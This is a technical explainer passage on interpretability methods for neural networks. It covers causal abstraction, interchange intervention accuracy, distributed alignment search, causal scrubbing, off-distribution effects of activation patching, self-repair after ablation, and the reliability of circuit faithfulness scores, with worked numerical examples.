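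$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big) = A_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates first and then intervenes on the algorithm. If the two sides always agree, the algorithm correctly predicts the network's behaviour under interventions as well as in normal operation.

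The definition comes from work on causality unrelated to interpretability. Beckers and Halpern gave a version of it in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019), after finding that an earlier definition was too broad and could relate models they considered significantly different. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) argue that most methods in mechanistic interpretability, including ablation and activation patching, are special cases of it. An explanation can satisfy the equation without being useful, because every circuit is a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

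### The hierarchical equality task

The standard example is a task that psychologists use to study relational reasoning. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither: $(a = b) = (c = d)$. The obvious algorithm computes "left pair equal" and "right pair equal", then checks whether these two values are the same.

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base but gives one variable the value it has on the source. Here the variable is "left pair equal":

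| Run | Left pair equal | Right pair equal | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 2, 3) | true | false | false |
| Source (1, 2, 5, 5) | false | true | false |
| Base, with the source's left value | false | false | **true** |

The answer is false on both inputs, but the algorithm predicts that the swap will make it true. A network can't match this prediction by repeating its answer to either input.

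Suppose a network stores $|a-b|$ in one neuron and $|c-d|$ in another, and outputs "true" if both numbers are zero or neither is. The two neurons hold 0 and 1 on the base input, and 1 and 0 on the source input. Copying the first neuron's value from the source run into the base run gives 1 and 1, so the network outputs "true", as predicted. Here the map $\tau$ turns 0 into "equal" and any other number into "unequal".

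Another algorithm could store a copy of the first object, $a$, and make all the comparisons in the last step. It solves the task equally well but predicts a different result for this pair of inputs. The first object is 1 in both, so swapping the stored copy leaves the answer false. Interchange interventions can therefore distinguish algorithms that give identical answers on every ordinary input.

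Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such predictions that the network matches:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P} \mathbf{1}\Big[\,N_{Z\leftarrow Z(s)}(b) = A_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)\,\Big]$$

Here $P$ is a set of base–source pairs, $V$ is the algorithm's variable, and $Z$ is the part of the network that supposedly holds it. $Z(s)$ and $V(s)$ are their values on the source $s$, and the bracket is 1 when the network's final answer matches the algorithm's. A researcher can swap several variables at once, with a separate source for each. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy.

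An IIA of 0.5 on this task is no evidence of a match, because an idle neuron could score the same. If $Z$ were idle, swapping it would never change the network's output. The algorithm's output would also stay the same whenever the base and source had the same left value, which happens half the time if half of all left pairs are equal.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues wrote the weights of a small network by hand so that four neurons handle the left pair and another four handle the right. With three possible objects, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. The network and the algorithm gave the same output for all of them. When a network learns the task through training, however, its weights don't show where the variables are, so researchers have to search for them.

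### Distributed alignment search

Until 2023, researchers mostly looked for each variable in its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, showed how this can fail with a network that computes "$x$ and $y$" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

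$$h_1 = x\cos 20^\circ - y\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x\sin 20^\circ + y\cos 20^\circ,$$

and it answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. It gets all four inputs right.

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping $x$ makes the algorithm output "true", since both values are now 1. If the researcher assumes that the first neuron holds $x$ and swaps that neuron, $h_1$ goes from −0.34 to 0.60 while $h_2$ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false". But if the researcher first rotates both activation vectors back by 20 degrees, their coordinates are $x$ and $y$. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, so the network outputs "true". The network does implement the algorithm, with each variable spread over both neurons.

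Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation from data. The researcher first picks a site, such as one layer of the network, and decides how many dimensions each variable gets. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and save the activation vectors at the site, $h_b$ and $h_s$.
2. Multiply both by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates the activation space.
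3. Replace the coordinates assigned to the variable in the base's rotated vector with those from the source.
4. Rotate back and let the rest of the network run on the base.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer after the matching swap, and adjust $R$ to reduce the difference.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$\hat{h} = R^{-1}\big((I-D)\,R\,h_b + D\,R\,h_s\big),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the chosen coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The loss is

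$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_N\big(y^{*} \mid b, \hat{h}\big),$$

where $y^{*}$ is the algorithm's answer and $p_N$ is the probability that the network gives it after the intervention. The network's weights, the algorithm, the site and the number of dimensions all stay fixed, so $R$ is the only thing that training can change.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality until it was perfectly accurate, then tested three algorithms. These are the IIAs for 16 neurons per layer and the largest subspaces they tried at that width:

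| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left equality only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| First object only | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The first layer thus appears to hold both equalities, while the algorithm that copies the first object does no better than chance. The best match between groups of neurons and the algorithm with both equalities was only 0.73. These figures are the best of three runs and come from the pairs used to train the rotation, so they are somewhat inflated.

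The 0.90 in the second row is odd because the algorithm that includes only the left equality is a less detailed version of the one that includes both. A perfect match with the detailed version should therefore guarantee a perfect match with the simpler one. The shortfall probably comes from the search or the size of the subspace, not the network. If so, a low IIA is only weak evidence against an algorithm, because a better rotation might exist.

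The choices that DAS leaves to the researcher can take a lot of computation to get right. *PLOT* (2026) notes that finding the relevant location can require separate fits at many sites. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns how many dimensions each variable needs. The basic method is still used on much larger models. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses DAS and IIA to study how Llama models reason about cyclic concepts.

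### Three assumptions about encoding

The rotation example shows that whether a network passes the test depends on where the researcher allows the variables to be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe this as the choice of an alignment map, an invertible function $\phi$ that re-expresses the activations before the swap. They distinguish three assumptions about how networks encode information, each allowing a different kind of map.

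The first is that individual neurons carry the information, which Sutter and colleagues call the privileged bases hypothesis. The map is then the identity, $\phi(h) = h$, and the researcher only has to choose which neurons to swap. Single neurons in language models do sometimes carry meaningful information, but many respond to several unrelated concepts, and swapping one of these would change all of those concepts.

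Under the linear representation hypothesis, information lies in linear subspaces, which need not align with individual neurons. DAS assumes this when it restricts the map to $\phi(h) = Rh$. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders also depend on this assumption.

The non-linear representation hypothesis allows any encoding, so $\phi$ can be any invertible function. Suppose two neurons represent a point in the plane, where the variable is the point's distance from the origin and the angle represents something else. Changing to polar coordinates separates the two, but no rotation can, because each coordinate would still depend on both. Real networks may also encode variables non-linearly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues cite the "onion" representations that Csordás and colleagues found in simple recurrent networks and that linear methods cannot access.

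Each assumption includes the previous one as a special case, so a more permissive map cannot lower the best achievable IIA. Sutter and colleagues repeated the hierarchical equality experiment with all three kinds. The identity map generally did worst, and linear maps again did much worse in the third layer than in the first. Non-linear maps, built from small invertible neural networks, reached nearly perfect IIA in every layer for the two algorithms that use equalities. The finding that the equalities are in layer 1 therefore depends on assuming that the network encodes them linearly.

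Nobody knows in advance how a network encodes things, so Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues want the theory to support any encoding and would leave it to experiments to show which ones are useful. But a more flexible map also makes the test easier to pass. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. Linear maps are a compromise, but they can also produce false positives, which *Parasite Features* (2026) traces to spurious pathways.

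### How far a high IIA goes

A high IIA on new pairs of inputs is much better evidence than an accurate probe, because it shows that the chosen subspace affects the output in the specific way the algorithm predicts.

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) under distributed alignment search (DAS) doesn't show that the network has already computed the variable at that site. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found this with BERT, an older language model, on a task of judging whether one sentence implies another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word ("taxi") implies the second ("car") and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. DAS found a perfect match in layer 9, with an IIA of 1.00.

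They then trained a second rotation inside the subspace for the word relation, which split it almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity (an IIA of 0.98). So the subspace seems to have held "taxi" and "car", not the fact that one implies the other. Swapping it brought in both words from the source, and later layers could compute the relation from them. The same check on the equality network gave an IIA of 0.51, so its subspace for left equality did not appear to contain the first object. Reporting only the first IIA would hide this difference between the two networks.

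A perfect IIA also does not guarantee that the equation defining causal abstraction holds. IIA compares only final outputs, so no swap will expose an intermediate variable in the algorithm that never affects the answer. Swapping one variable at a time can miss errors that appear only when several change together, which is why the check on the handwritten network included two sources. IIA is also an average, whereas a stricter measure proposed by Beckers and colleagues in 2019 takes the largest discrepancy over all interventions.

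A more basic restriction is that interchange interventions only insert values that the network produces on some input. Sutter and colleagues call these input-restricted interventions, and distinguish them from the full set of interventions under which a strong abstraction must hold. If the inputs in the earlier example are always whole numbers, the neuron that stores $|a-b|$ never holds 0.5 or −1. Interchange interventions therefore never insert those values, so the network could respond to them in any way and still have an IIA of 1.

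This matters little for explaining how the network handles those inputs, but it matters a great deal for controlling a model by pushing a feature beyond its usual range. It can also matter when a new kind of input produces new values. Even swapping natural values can leave the network in an off-distribution state, as with the Louvre and Colosseum prompts.

A larger activation space also gives DAS more subspaces to choose from. As a control, Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks, whose accuracy on hierarchical equality was at chance. The IIA was also at chance in small networks, but it rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They took the results as reassurance that DAS cannot create new behaviour from random structure. That seems fair for their small networks, but language models have thousands of dimensions per layer. An IIA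 well above chance should count as weaker evidence of a match when an untrained model of the same size can also reach it.

### Causal scrubbing

In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a different formal test. A hypothesis about a network implies which activations can be exchanged without affecting the network's behaviour. The test makes as many of those exchanges as possible at once and measures how much of the behaviour survives.

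To state a hypothesis, researchers draw the network as a graph, draw a simpler graph of the proposed computation, and specify which nodes correspond. There are then two kinds of permitted replacement. If a component is supposed to represent some value, its activation can come from any other input on which that value is the same. If the component is supposed to be irrelevant, its activation can come from any input at all. For hierarchical equality with the input (1, 1, 2, 3), the replacements could be:

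| Component | What it supposedly represents | Permitted source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left component | Left pair equal (true) | Any input with an equal left pair | (4, 4, 1, 6) |
| Right component | Right pair equal (false) | Any input with an unequal right pair | (3, 5, 7, 2) |
| All others | Nothing relevant | Any input | (6, 2, 5, 5) |

If the hypothesis is right, the network should still output "false". An interchange intervention is usually designed to change the answer in a predicted way, whereas causal scrubbing is designed to preserve it.

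The procedure then works backwards from the output. The left component should depend only on the first two objects, so when the network computes its activation for (4, 4, 1, 6), the last two objects can come from another input. Each path through the network gets its own inputs, even if two paths share a component. This lets the test check claims about connections, such as the claim that a head matters only through its effect on one particular later head.

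Redwood Research first applied the test to a small transformer that classifies bracket sequences as balanced or unbalanced. They claimed that three heads pass the relevant information to the output. Two check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, and the third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. They also specified what these heads read from earlier in the network. On a scale where 100% is the loss of the untouched model and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels, the model kept 88% of its performance when the hypothesis specified the inputs to the first two heads, 84% when it specified the input to the third, and 72% with all the claims together. In that last test, a single run mixed activations from up to 51 inputs. More specific hypotheses permit more replacements, so they are harder to get right.

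The second application was to induction, where a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" after the next "A". The usual account of induction in a two-layer model recovered only 35% of the performance, which is a good reason to test even mechanisms that many people think they understand. The researchers raised the figure to 86% by letting information flow through more paths, such as by allowing the heads to match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

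It is less clear what the scores mean. One of the researchers later wrote that they were confused about how to interpret them and didn't know whether an explanation that scores 50% is mostly right or basically wrong. Buck Shlegeris, a member of the team and possibly the same researcher, wrote that the negative results had led the group to abandon interpretability. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Another researcher replied that the test had worked well on toy models, where an explanation of modular arithmetic had held up.

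### False hypotheses that each test can reject

Both tests resample activations from other inputs, but they use the proposed algorithm differently. Interchange interventions run the algorithm to predict a new answer. Causal scrubbing uses it only to decide which inputs are equivalent, and never intervenes on it. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing therefore tests whether the network and the algorithm group inputs in the same way, which is a weaker claim than the hypothesis itself. The following table shows the results of the two tests on false hypotheses about a network that computes both equalities.

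| False hypothesis | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| The last step is "or", not "are the two values the same?" | Reject it | Does not reject it |
| The left component represents the whole input, and so does every other component | Reject it | Does not reject it |
| A component that carries the right equality is irrelevant | Reject it only if the right variable is among those swapped | Rejects it |
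| A component represents a property that always coincides with the real one | Do not reject it | Does not reject it |

In the first row, the earlier swap made both equalities false. "Or" would then give "false", but the network answers "true". Causal scrubbing makes the same replacements under either hypothesis, because the last step doesn't affect which inputs are equivalent. In the second row, no two different inputs are equivalent, so scrubbing can't replace anything and the network scores 100%. But an interchange intervention on the left component would fail, because the network would take only the left equality from the source instead of the whole input.

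Causal scrubbing has the advantage in the third row. Suppose the hypothesis assigns the right-hand equality to the wrong component. If researchers swap only the left-hand variable, the component that actually carries the right-hand equality still runs on the base input and supplies the correct value. Scrubbing gives that component a value from a random input, so the network's answers become unreliable. Like ablation, though, scrubbing can overrate a hypothesis that leaves out components that work against the correct answer, such as the negative name mover heads in Redwood Research's example.

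Neither test can detect the case in the fourth row without different inputs. For example, suppose a network given the IOI templates selects the name that occurs once. A researcher who thinks it selects the name that is not the subject of the last clause will get the same IIA and scrubbing score as one who has it right.

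## Interventions that put the network in states it does not reach by itself

Ablation, patching, interchange interventions and causal scrubbing all make the network continue from activations that a researcher has assembled. Researchers use these methods to learn how the network works on ordinary inputs, but the results are informative about this only if later layers treat the altered state much as they would treat a natural one. The concern is that common interventions produce states that differ from natural ones, sometimes in ways that later layers respond to. A patch could then produce exactly the predicted answer even though the explanation being tested is wrong.

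The first premise is true of any test of a mechanism, but not of attempts to steer a model, where only the result matters. Grant and colleagues support the third premise with a proof and measurements. The second premise needs the most care, because many unnatural states do not invalidate the conclusion.

### Why a swap can leave the natural range

Suppose that a layer has two neurons, and that its states on inputs of one class fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. A researcher takes the first neuron's value from a source state $c+u$ and the second neuron's value from a target state $c+v$. The patched state is

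$$\hat{h} = c + (u_1, v_2), \qquad \lVert \hat{h} - c \rVert = \sqrt{u_1^2 + v_2^2}.$$

If $u = (r, 0)$ and $v = (0, r)$, the source and the target both lie on the edge of the disc, but the patched state lies at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the center, about 41% farther out than the edge. Each neuron holds a value that it takes on some natural input, although no natural input produces this combination of values.

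Grant and colleagues prove that, for almost any shape the set of natural states can have, swapping neuron values between natural states can produce a state outside the set. If every swap gave another natural state, a researcher could start from one natural state and replace its neuron values one at a time with values from others, eventually reaching any combination of values that the neurons take separately. The set would therefore have to include all those combinations. The only convex shapes that do are boxes whose sides line up with the neuron axes, so swaps are safe only when the values one neuron can take do not depend on the values of the others.

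The proof shows that some swaps leave the natural range, but not that most do. If the states fill the disc evenly, only about 9% of randomly chosen pairs give a point outside it. Researchers have to measure how far real interventions stray.

Grant and colleagues measured how much the states produced by three intervention methods differ from those the network reaches by itself. The first, mean-difference patching, adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions to move the network from one condition to the other. The second replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. They tested these two on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the third, Boundless DAS, on another Llama-based model. They compared natural and intervened states by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance one has to move the points of one set to turn it into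 the other. For all three methods, this distance was greater than a baseline calculated from natural states alone, even though the interventions changed the models' behaviour as intended. The researchers add that this does not make the methods invalid or their conclusions wrong.

### Divergence that later layers ignore

Grant and colleagues call the gap between intervened and natural states divergence, and they call it harmless to a claim if it makes no difference to the computation that the claim is about. Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of two neurons. Adding 5 to the first and subtracting 5 from the second may create a state that no input produces, but nothing downstream changes. In general, if $W$ is the next layer's weight matrix and $v$ is a change for which $Wv = 0$, then

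$$W(h+v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.$$

The same idea extends to all the computation after the intervention. If $f$ is that computation, a change $v$ is behaviourally null on a set of states $X$ when $f(h+v) = f(h)$ for every $h$ in $X$.

Natural variation can produce harmless divergence too. For example, a layer might store a number twice, while later layers use only the sign of the second copy. If a researcher runs an input where the number is 9 but replaces the second copy with the 2 from another input, the layer holds the pair (9, 2), which no ordinary input produces. The sign is still positive, so the output stays the same. The researcher can correctly conclude that later layers read the sign from that copy.

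Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim being tested. In the first example, the sum is right, but a researcher measuring the first neuron's contribution to it would be off by 5 times that neuron's weight. A researcher may also want to change a direction that the network supposedly ignores, to check that the network does ignore it. Grant and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone can list divergences that are harmless for every claim.

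### A small network with a hidden pathway

Divergence is harmful, or "pernicious", when it undermines the claim. The typical case involves a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or group of components that is silent on natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a network that is small enough to check by hand. It receives four numbers and computes three hidden units:

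$$
\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}
$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The network adds up the three units and outputs "class A" if the total is above 0. Each class has two natural states, case 1 and case 2.

The researcher wants to turn class B into class A by mean-difference patching. The average class-A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average class-B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the patch adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

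| State | $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

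The patch succeeds in both cases. In case 1, the whole total comes from $u_3$, which is 0 for all four natural states and so plays no part in recognising any natural example. A researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the patch had found the direction the network uses to recognise class A. In case 2, the patched state is also unnatural, but the total comes from $u_1$, the unit that recognises case 1 of class A. The same patch can therefore work through a hidden pathway on one input and a normal one on another.

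Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the patched state onto the convex hull of the natural class-A states, which is the set of all their weighted averages. They report that $u_3$ then drops to 0 and the answer no longer changes to A, and they take this to confirm that divergence caused the original result. The arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion, because the projection also cancels the success in case 2, which did not need $u_3$. Both patched states project to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are 0.

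That point is the average of the two class-A states, but the network does not assign it to class A. A state can therefore lie inside the convex hull without being natural. The example is delicate, because every other point on the line between the two states gives a total above 0. But mean ablation also inserts averages, so it carries the same risk.

### A change that appears only in another context

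A patch can also have an effect that does not show in the test at all. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a number $v_4$ that represents the context, and with a third possible answer, class C. The scores are now

$$
y_A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = u_3 + v_4 - 1,
$$

and the highest score wins, with ties going to the earlier letter. After the patch in case 1, $u_3$ is 0.5, so $y_A$ and $y_B$ are both 0.25 and the network answers A, as the researcher intended. But $y_C$ is $v_4 - 0.5$, which is higher than 0.25 as soon as $v_4$ exceeds 0.75. For natural states, $y_C$ is $v_4 - 1$, so class C cannot win unless $v_4$ exceeds 1.25. (Grant and colleagues give this limit as 1, but the scores put it at 1.25.)

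If every test prompt has $v_4 = 0$, the patch looks perfect. When $v_4 = 1$, the patched network outputs C, although no natural state would produce C there. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They acknowledge that nobody can find every such change, because that would require testing every context. They recommend that researchers report any divergence that later layers might respond to, and repeat their interventions in several contexts. Dormant changes matter more when an intervention stays in place, as with a steering vector in a deployed model, than when a researcher patches a model once to learn about it.

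### Telling harmful divergence from harmless

The obvious safeguard is to measure how far an intervened state is from natural ones and distrust the results when the distance is large. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to models with about 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every prompt in the benchmark, so the models behaved normally. After an intervention succeeded, the researchers could switch the pathways off and see whether the success disappeared. If it did, the intervention had produced the right answer through the planted pathways instead of the model's normal mechanism.

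The researchers scored each detection method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one, with 0.5 being chance. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46 across the models. Successes that depended on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than genuine ones. The researchers suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the model's choice, while a genuine success often requires a larger change.

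Their own method instead forces each neuron in later layers back into the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision is lost. In the network above, it would set $u_3$ to 0, which would remove the success in case 1 but not the one in case 2. The method scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, as with the corner of the disc, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that also accounts for combinations did better on most, but not all, of these tasks.

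The researchers then applied the range test to unmodified models. For full patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied heavily on out-of-range activity, which is some reassurance about everyday practice, at least for three simple tasks. The result is little evidence about unusual combinations of ordinary values, which swapping tends to create, because the same test caught at most 2.6% of the successes that came through planted pathways of that kind. The next section covers a dispute about subspace patching, which is partly about how often such pathways exist in unmodified models.

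### Self-repair after an ablation

A hidden pathway makes a component look responsible for something it does not normally do. Ablation can have the opposite effect and make an important component look unimportant. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the first known example was the backup name mover heads in the IOI circuit, which compensate when the name mover heads are ablated.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, put a number on the compensation. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through any later component. If nothing else in the network responded to the ablation, the logit would fall by exactly that amount. Self-repair is the difference:

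$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. A researcher who judged the head by the ablation alone would underestimate its contribution by more than half.

*The Hydra Effect* found the same thing with whole attention layers, in a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts. When one attention layer was ablated, a later one contributed more to the answer, and late MLP blocks that normally lower the answer's score lowered it less. For most layers, ablation reduced the score by less than the layer's direct effect, even though it also deprived later layers of information they use. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to produce such backups.

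Rushing and Nanda then tested individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text, to see whether self-repair was limited to a few tasks. Many heads in later layers showed it, but the repair was usually incomplete. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Because the amount of repair varied widely from token to token, no simple correction, such as adding back 70%, would recover a head's true importance on a particular prompt.

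Perhaps 30% of the repair, they found, involves no other head or MLP block at all. Before a model calculates its logits, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's size. Ablating a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the divisor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains is amplified. For a head in the last layer, the effect is roughly

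$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the ablation reduces the divisor so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The 2% increase applies to the whole logit, so it adds 0.30, while removing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. For one head, on the tokens where it contributed most, the ratio was above 1 in 91% of cases after resample ablation and in all cases after zero ablation.

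This part of the repair is a side effect of the intervention, so it doesn't show that the model has a backup. Later components contribute to other parts of the repair. Rushing and Nanda found small sets of neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and cancel less once the head is removed.

### Backups or counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating components are active all along, whereas the word "backup" suggests that they wait until another component fails. The paper calls them counterweights, which oppose a signal in proportion to its strength, so weakening the signal weakens the opposition.

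To distinguish the two accounts, the researchers varied the signal by degrees instead of deleting it. They asked models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons per model that carried over half of the effect on the verdict. For each pair of matching statements, one true and one false, they set such a neuron to chosen values on a scale $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value, at $\lambda = -1$ it has the value from the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. A backup that switches on after a failure should stay flat and then rise past some threshold. A counterweight should follow a straight line:

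$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

Here $E_r$ is the later component's contribution to the correct verdict, $\text{own}_r$ is the part of that contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and $\gamma_r$ is negative for a counterweight.

Of 81 later directions that the neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 passed the signal on. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ predicted the responses at intermediate values with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. In the IOI circuit, the responses of seven of the ten testable heads fitted a line, and all seven heads were counterweights.

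On the same scale, an ordinary ablation can land far from natural values. Suppose the neuron holds 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The halfway value is 3, so a value $v$ on the true statement corresponds to $\lambda = v - 3$. Zero ablation therefore lands at −3, which replaces the information that the statement is true with a signal for "false" three times as strong as any the pair produces, rather than just removing it. The scale is reversed on the false statement, so setting the neuron to 0 there lands at +3 and strengthens the correct signal. Mean ablation lands near the halfway point on average, but it can miss by a lot on pairs whose two values are close together. With resample ablation, the result depends on which other prompt supplies the value.

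The evidence for a straight-line response is good between $\lambda = -1$ and $\lambda = 1$. Outside that range the responses level off, so the line doesn't describe more extreme ablations. The study also covers only one kind of question, with a one-token answer, and the researchers picked directions whose connection with truth or falsity could be read from the weights. Thirteen of the 81 directions and three of the ten IOI heads did not fit. The results therefore don't rule out components that switch on in response to damage.

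An explanation of the intact network could reasonably leave out a component that starts working only after an ablation, but it would be incomplete without a component that opposes the signal all the time. In either case, a small drop after ablating a component does not prove that the ablated component had a small role.

Compensation can also occur when no component is removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports it after quantization, which stores weights at lower precision and leaves the affected heads running, but less accurately. To find the compensating components, researchers can remove the main ones first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads by how much each one's importance grew after the three name movers were removed. This ranking separated the eight known backup heads from the rest with a score of 0.94, on the same scale as the AUROC above. Ablating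 heads one at a time in the intact model scored 0.60.

### Circuits judged in an altered context

A faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit, so the components inside it receive inputs they would not get in the intact model. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion and ask whether it could make researchers choose the worse of two circuits.

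Each pair consisted of circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit would have an advantage. The faithfulness score measured how close a circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's on 100 prompts. This score was checked against $Q$, which was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts. In one task, Greater-Than, a model completes a sentence like "The siege lasted from 1743 to 17" with a later year. For that task, $Q$ was how often the circuit's year was later than the starting year. A pair was misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score had the lower $Q$.

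In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues made variants of known circuits by removing some components and adding the same number of others. They used no search method, so any errors had to come from the scoring. On Greater-Than, resample ablation misranked 4.4% of variant pairs and zero ablation misranked 53.4%. In the pairs that zero ablation misranked, the circuit it ranked higher had a $Q$ that was on average 26 percentage points lower than the other circuit's.

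They then compared circuits that four automated methods found in language models. EAP estimates the effect of each connection from a gradient, and EAP-IG, which Li and Subramani used, refines EAP. ACDC tests connections by removing them one by one, and keeps those that matter. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep by gradient descent. The table gives the results for four tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than.

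| Method | Misranked, resample ablation | Average loss in $Q$ (points) | Misranked, zero ablation | Average loss in $Q$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 44.1% | 4.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 37.6% | 1.4 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 39.9% | 1.4 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 | 42.9% | 11.8 |

Resample ablation misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, but the resulting losses were small. Each circuit ran on 100 test prompts with replacement signals from three other prompts, which gives 300 answers on most tasks. A loss of 1 or 2 percentage points is therefore only three to six answers. Many of the misranked pairs were close to ties, and some would probably change order with a different sample of prompts. The losses under zero ablation were larger and are harder to attribute to sampling.

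A more basic difficulty is that Geng and colleagues measured $Q$ under resample ablation, so their reference measure also comes from an altered network. When they score faithfulness by resampling too, a misranking means that two measures of the same altered network disagree, one based on probabilities and the other on answers. When they score it by zero ablation, a misranking means that zero ablation and resampling favour different circuits. Neither comparison is with the circuit as it runs in the intact model. It is hard to see how to make that comparison, because isolating a circuit means replacing the activations in the rest of the network.

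Three results still support trusting $Q$ more than a zero-ablation score. The published IOI circuit matched the model on 99% of answers, circuits known to be correct by construction matched on at least 97%, and variants generally did worse the more of the original circuit they had lost. But Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without sharing its mechanism, so their results concern only behaviour.

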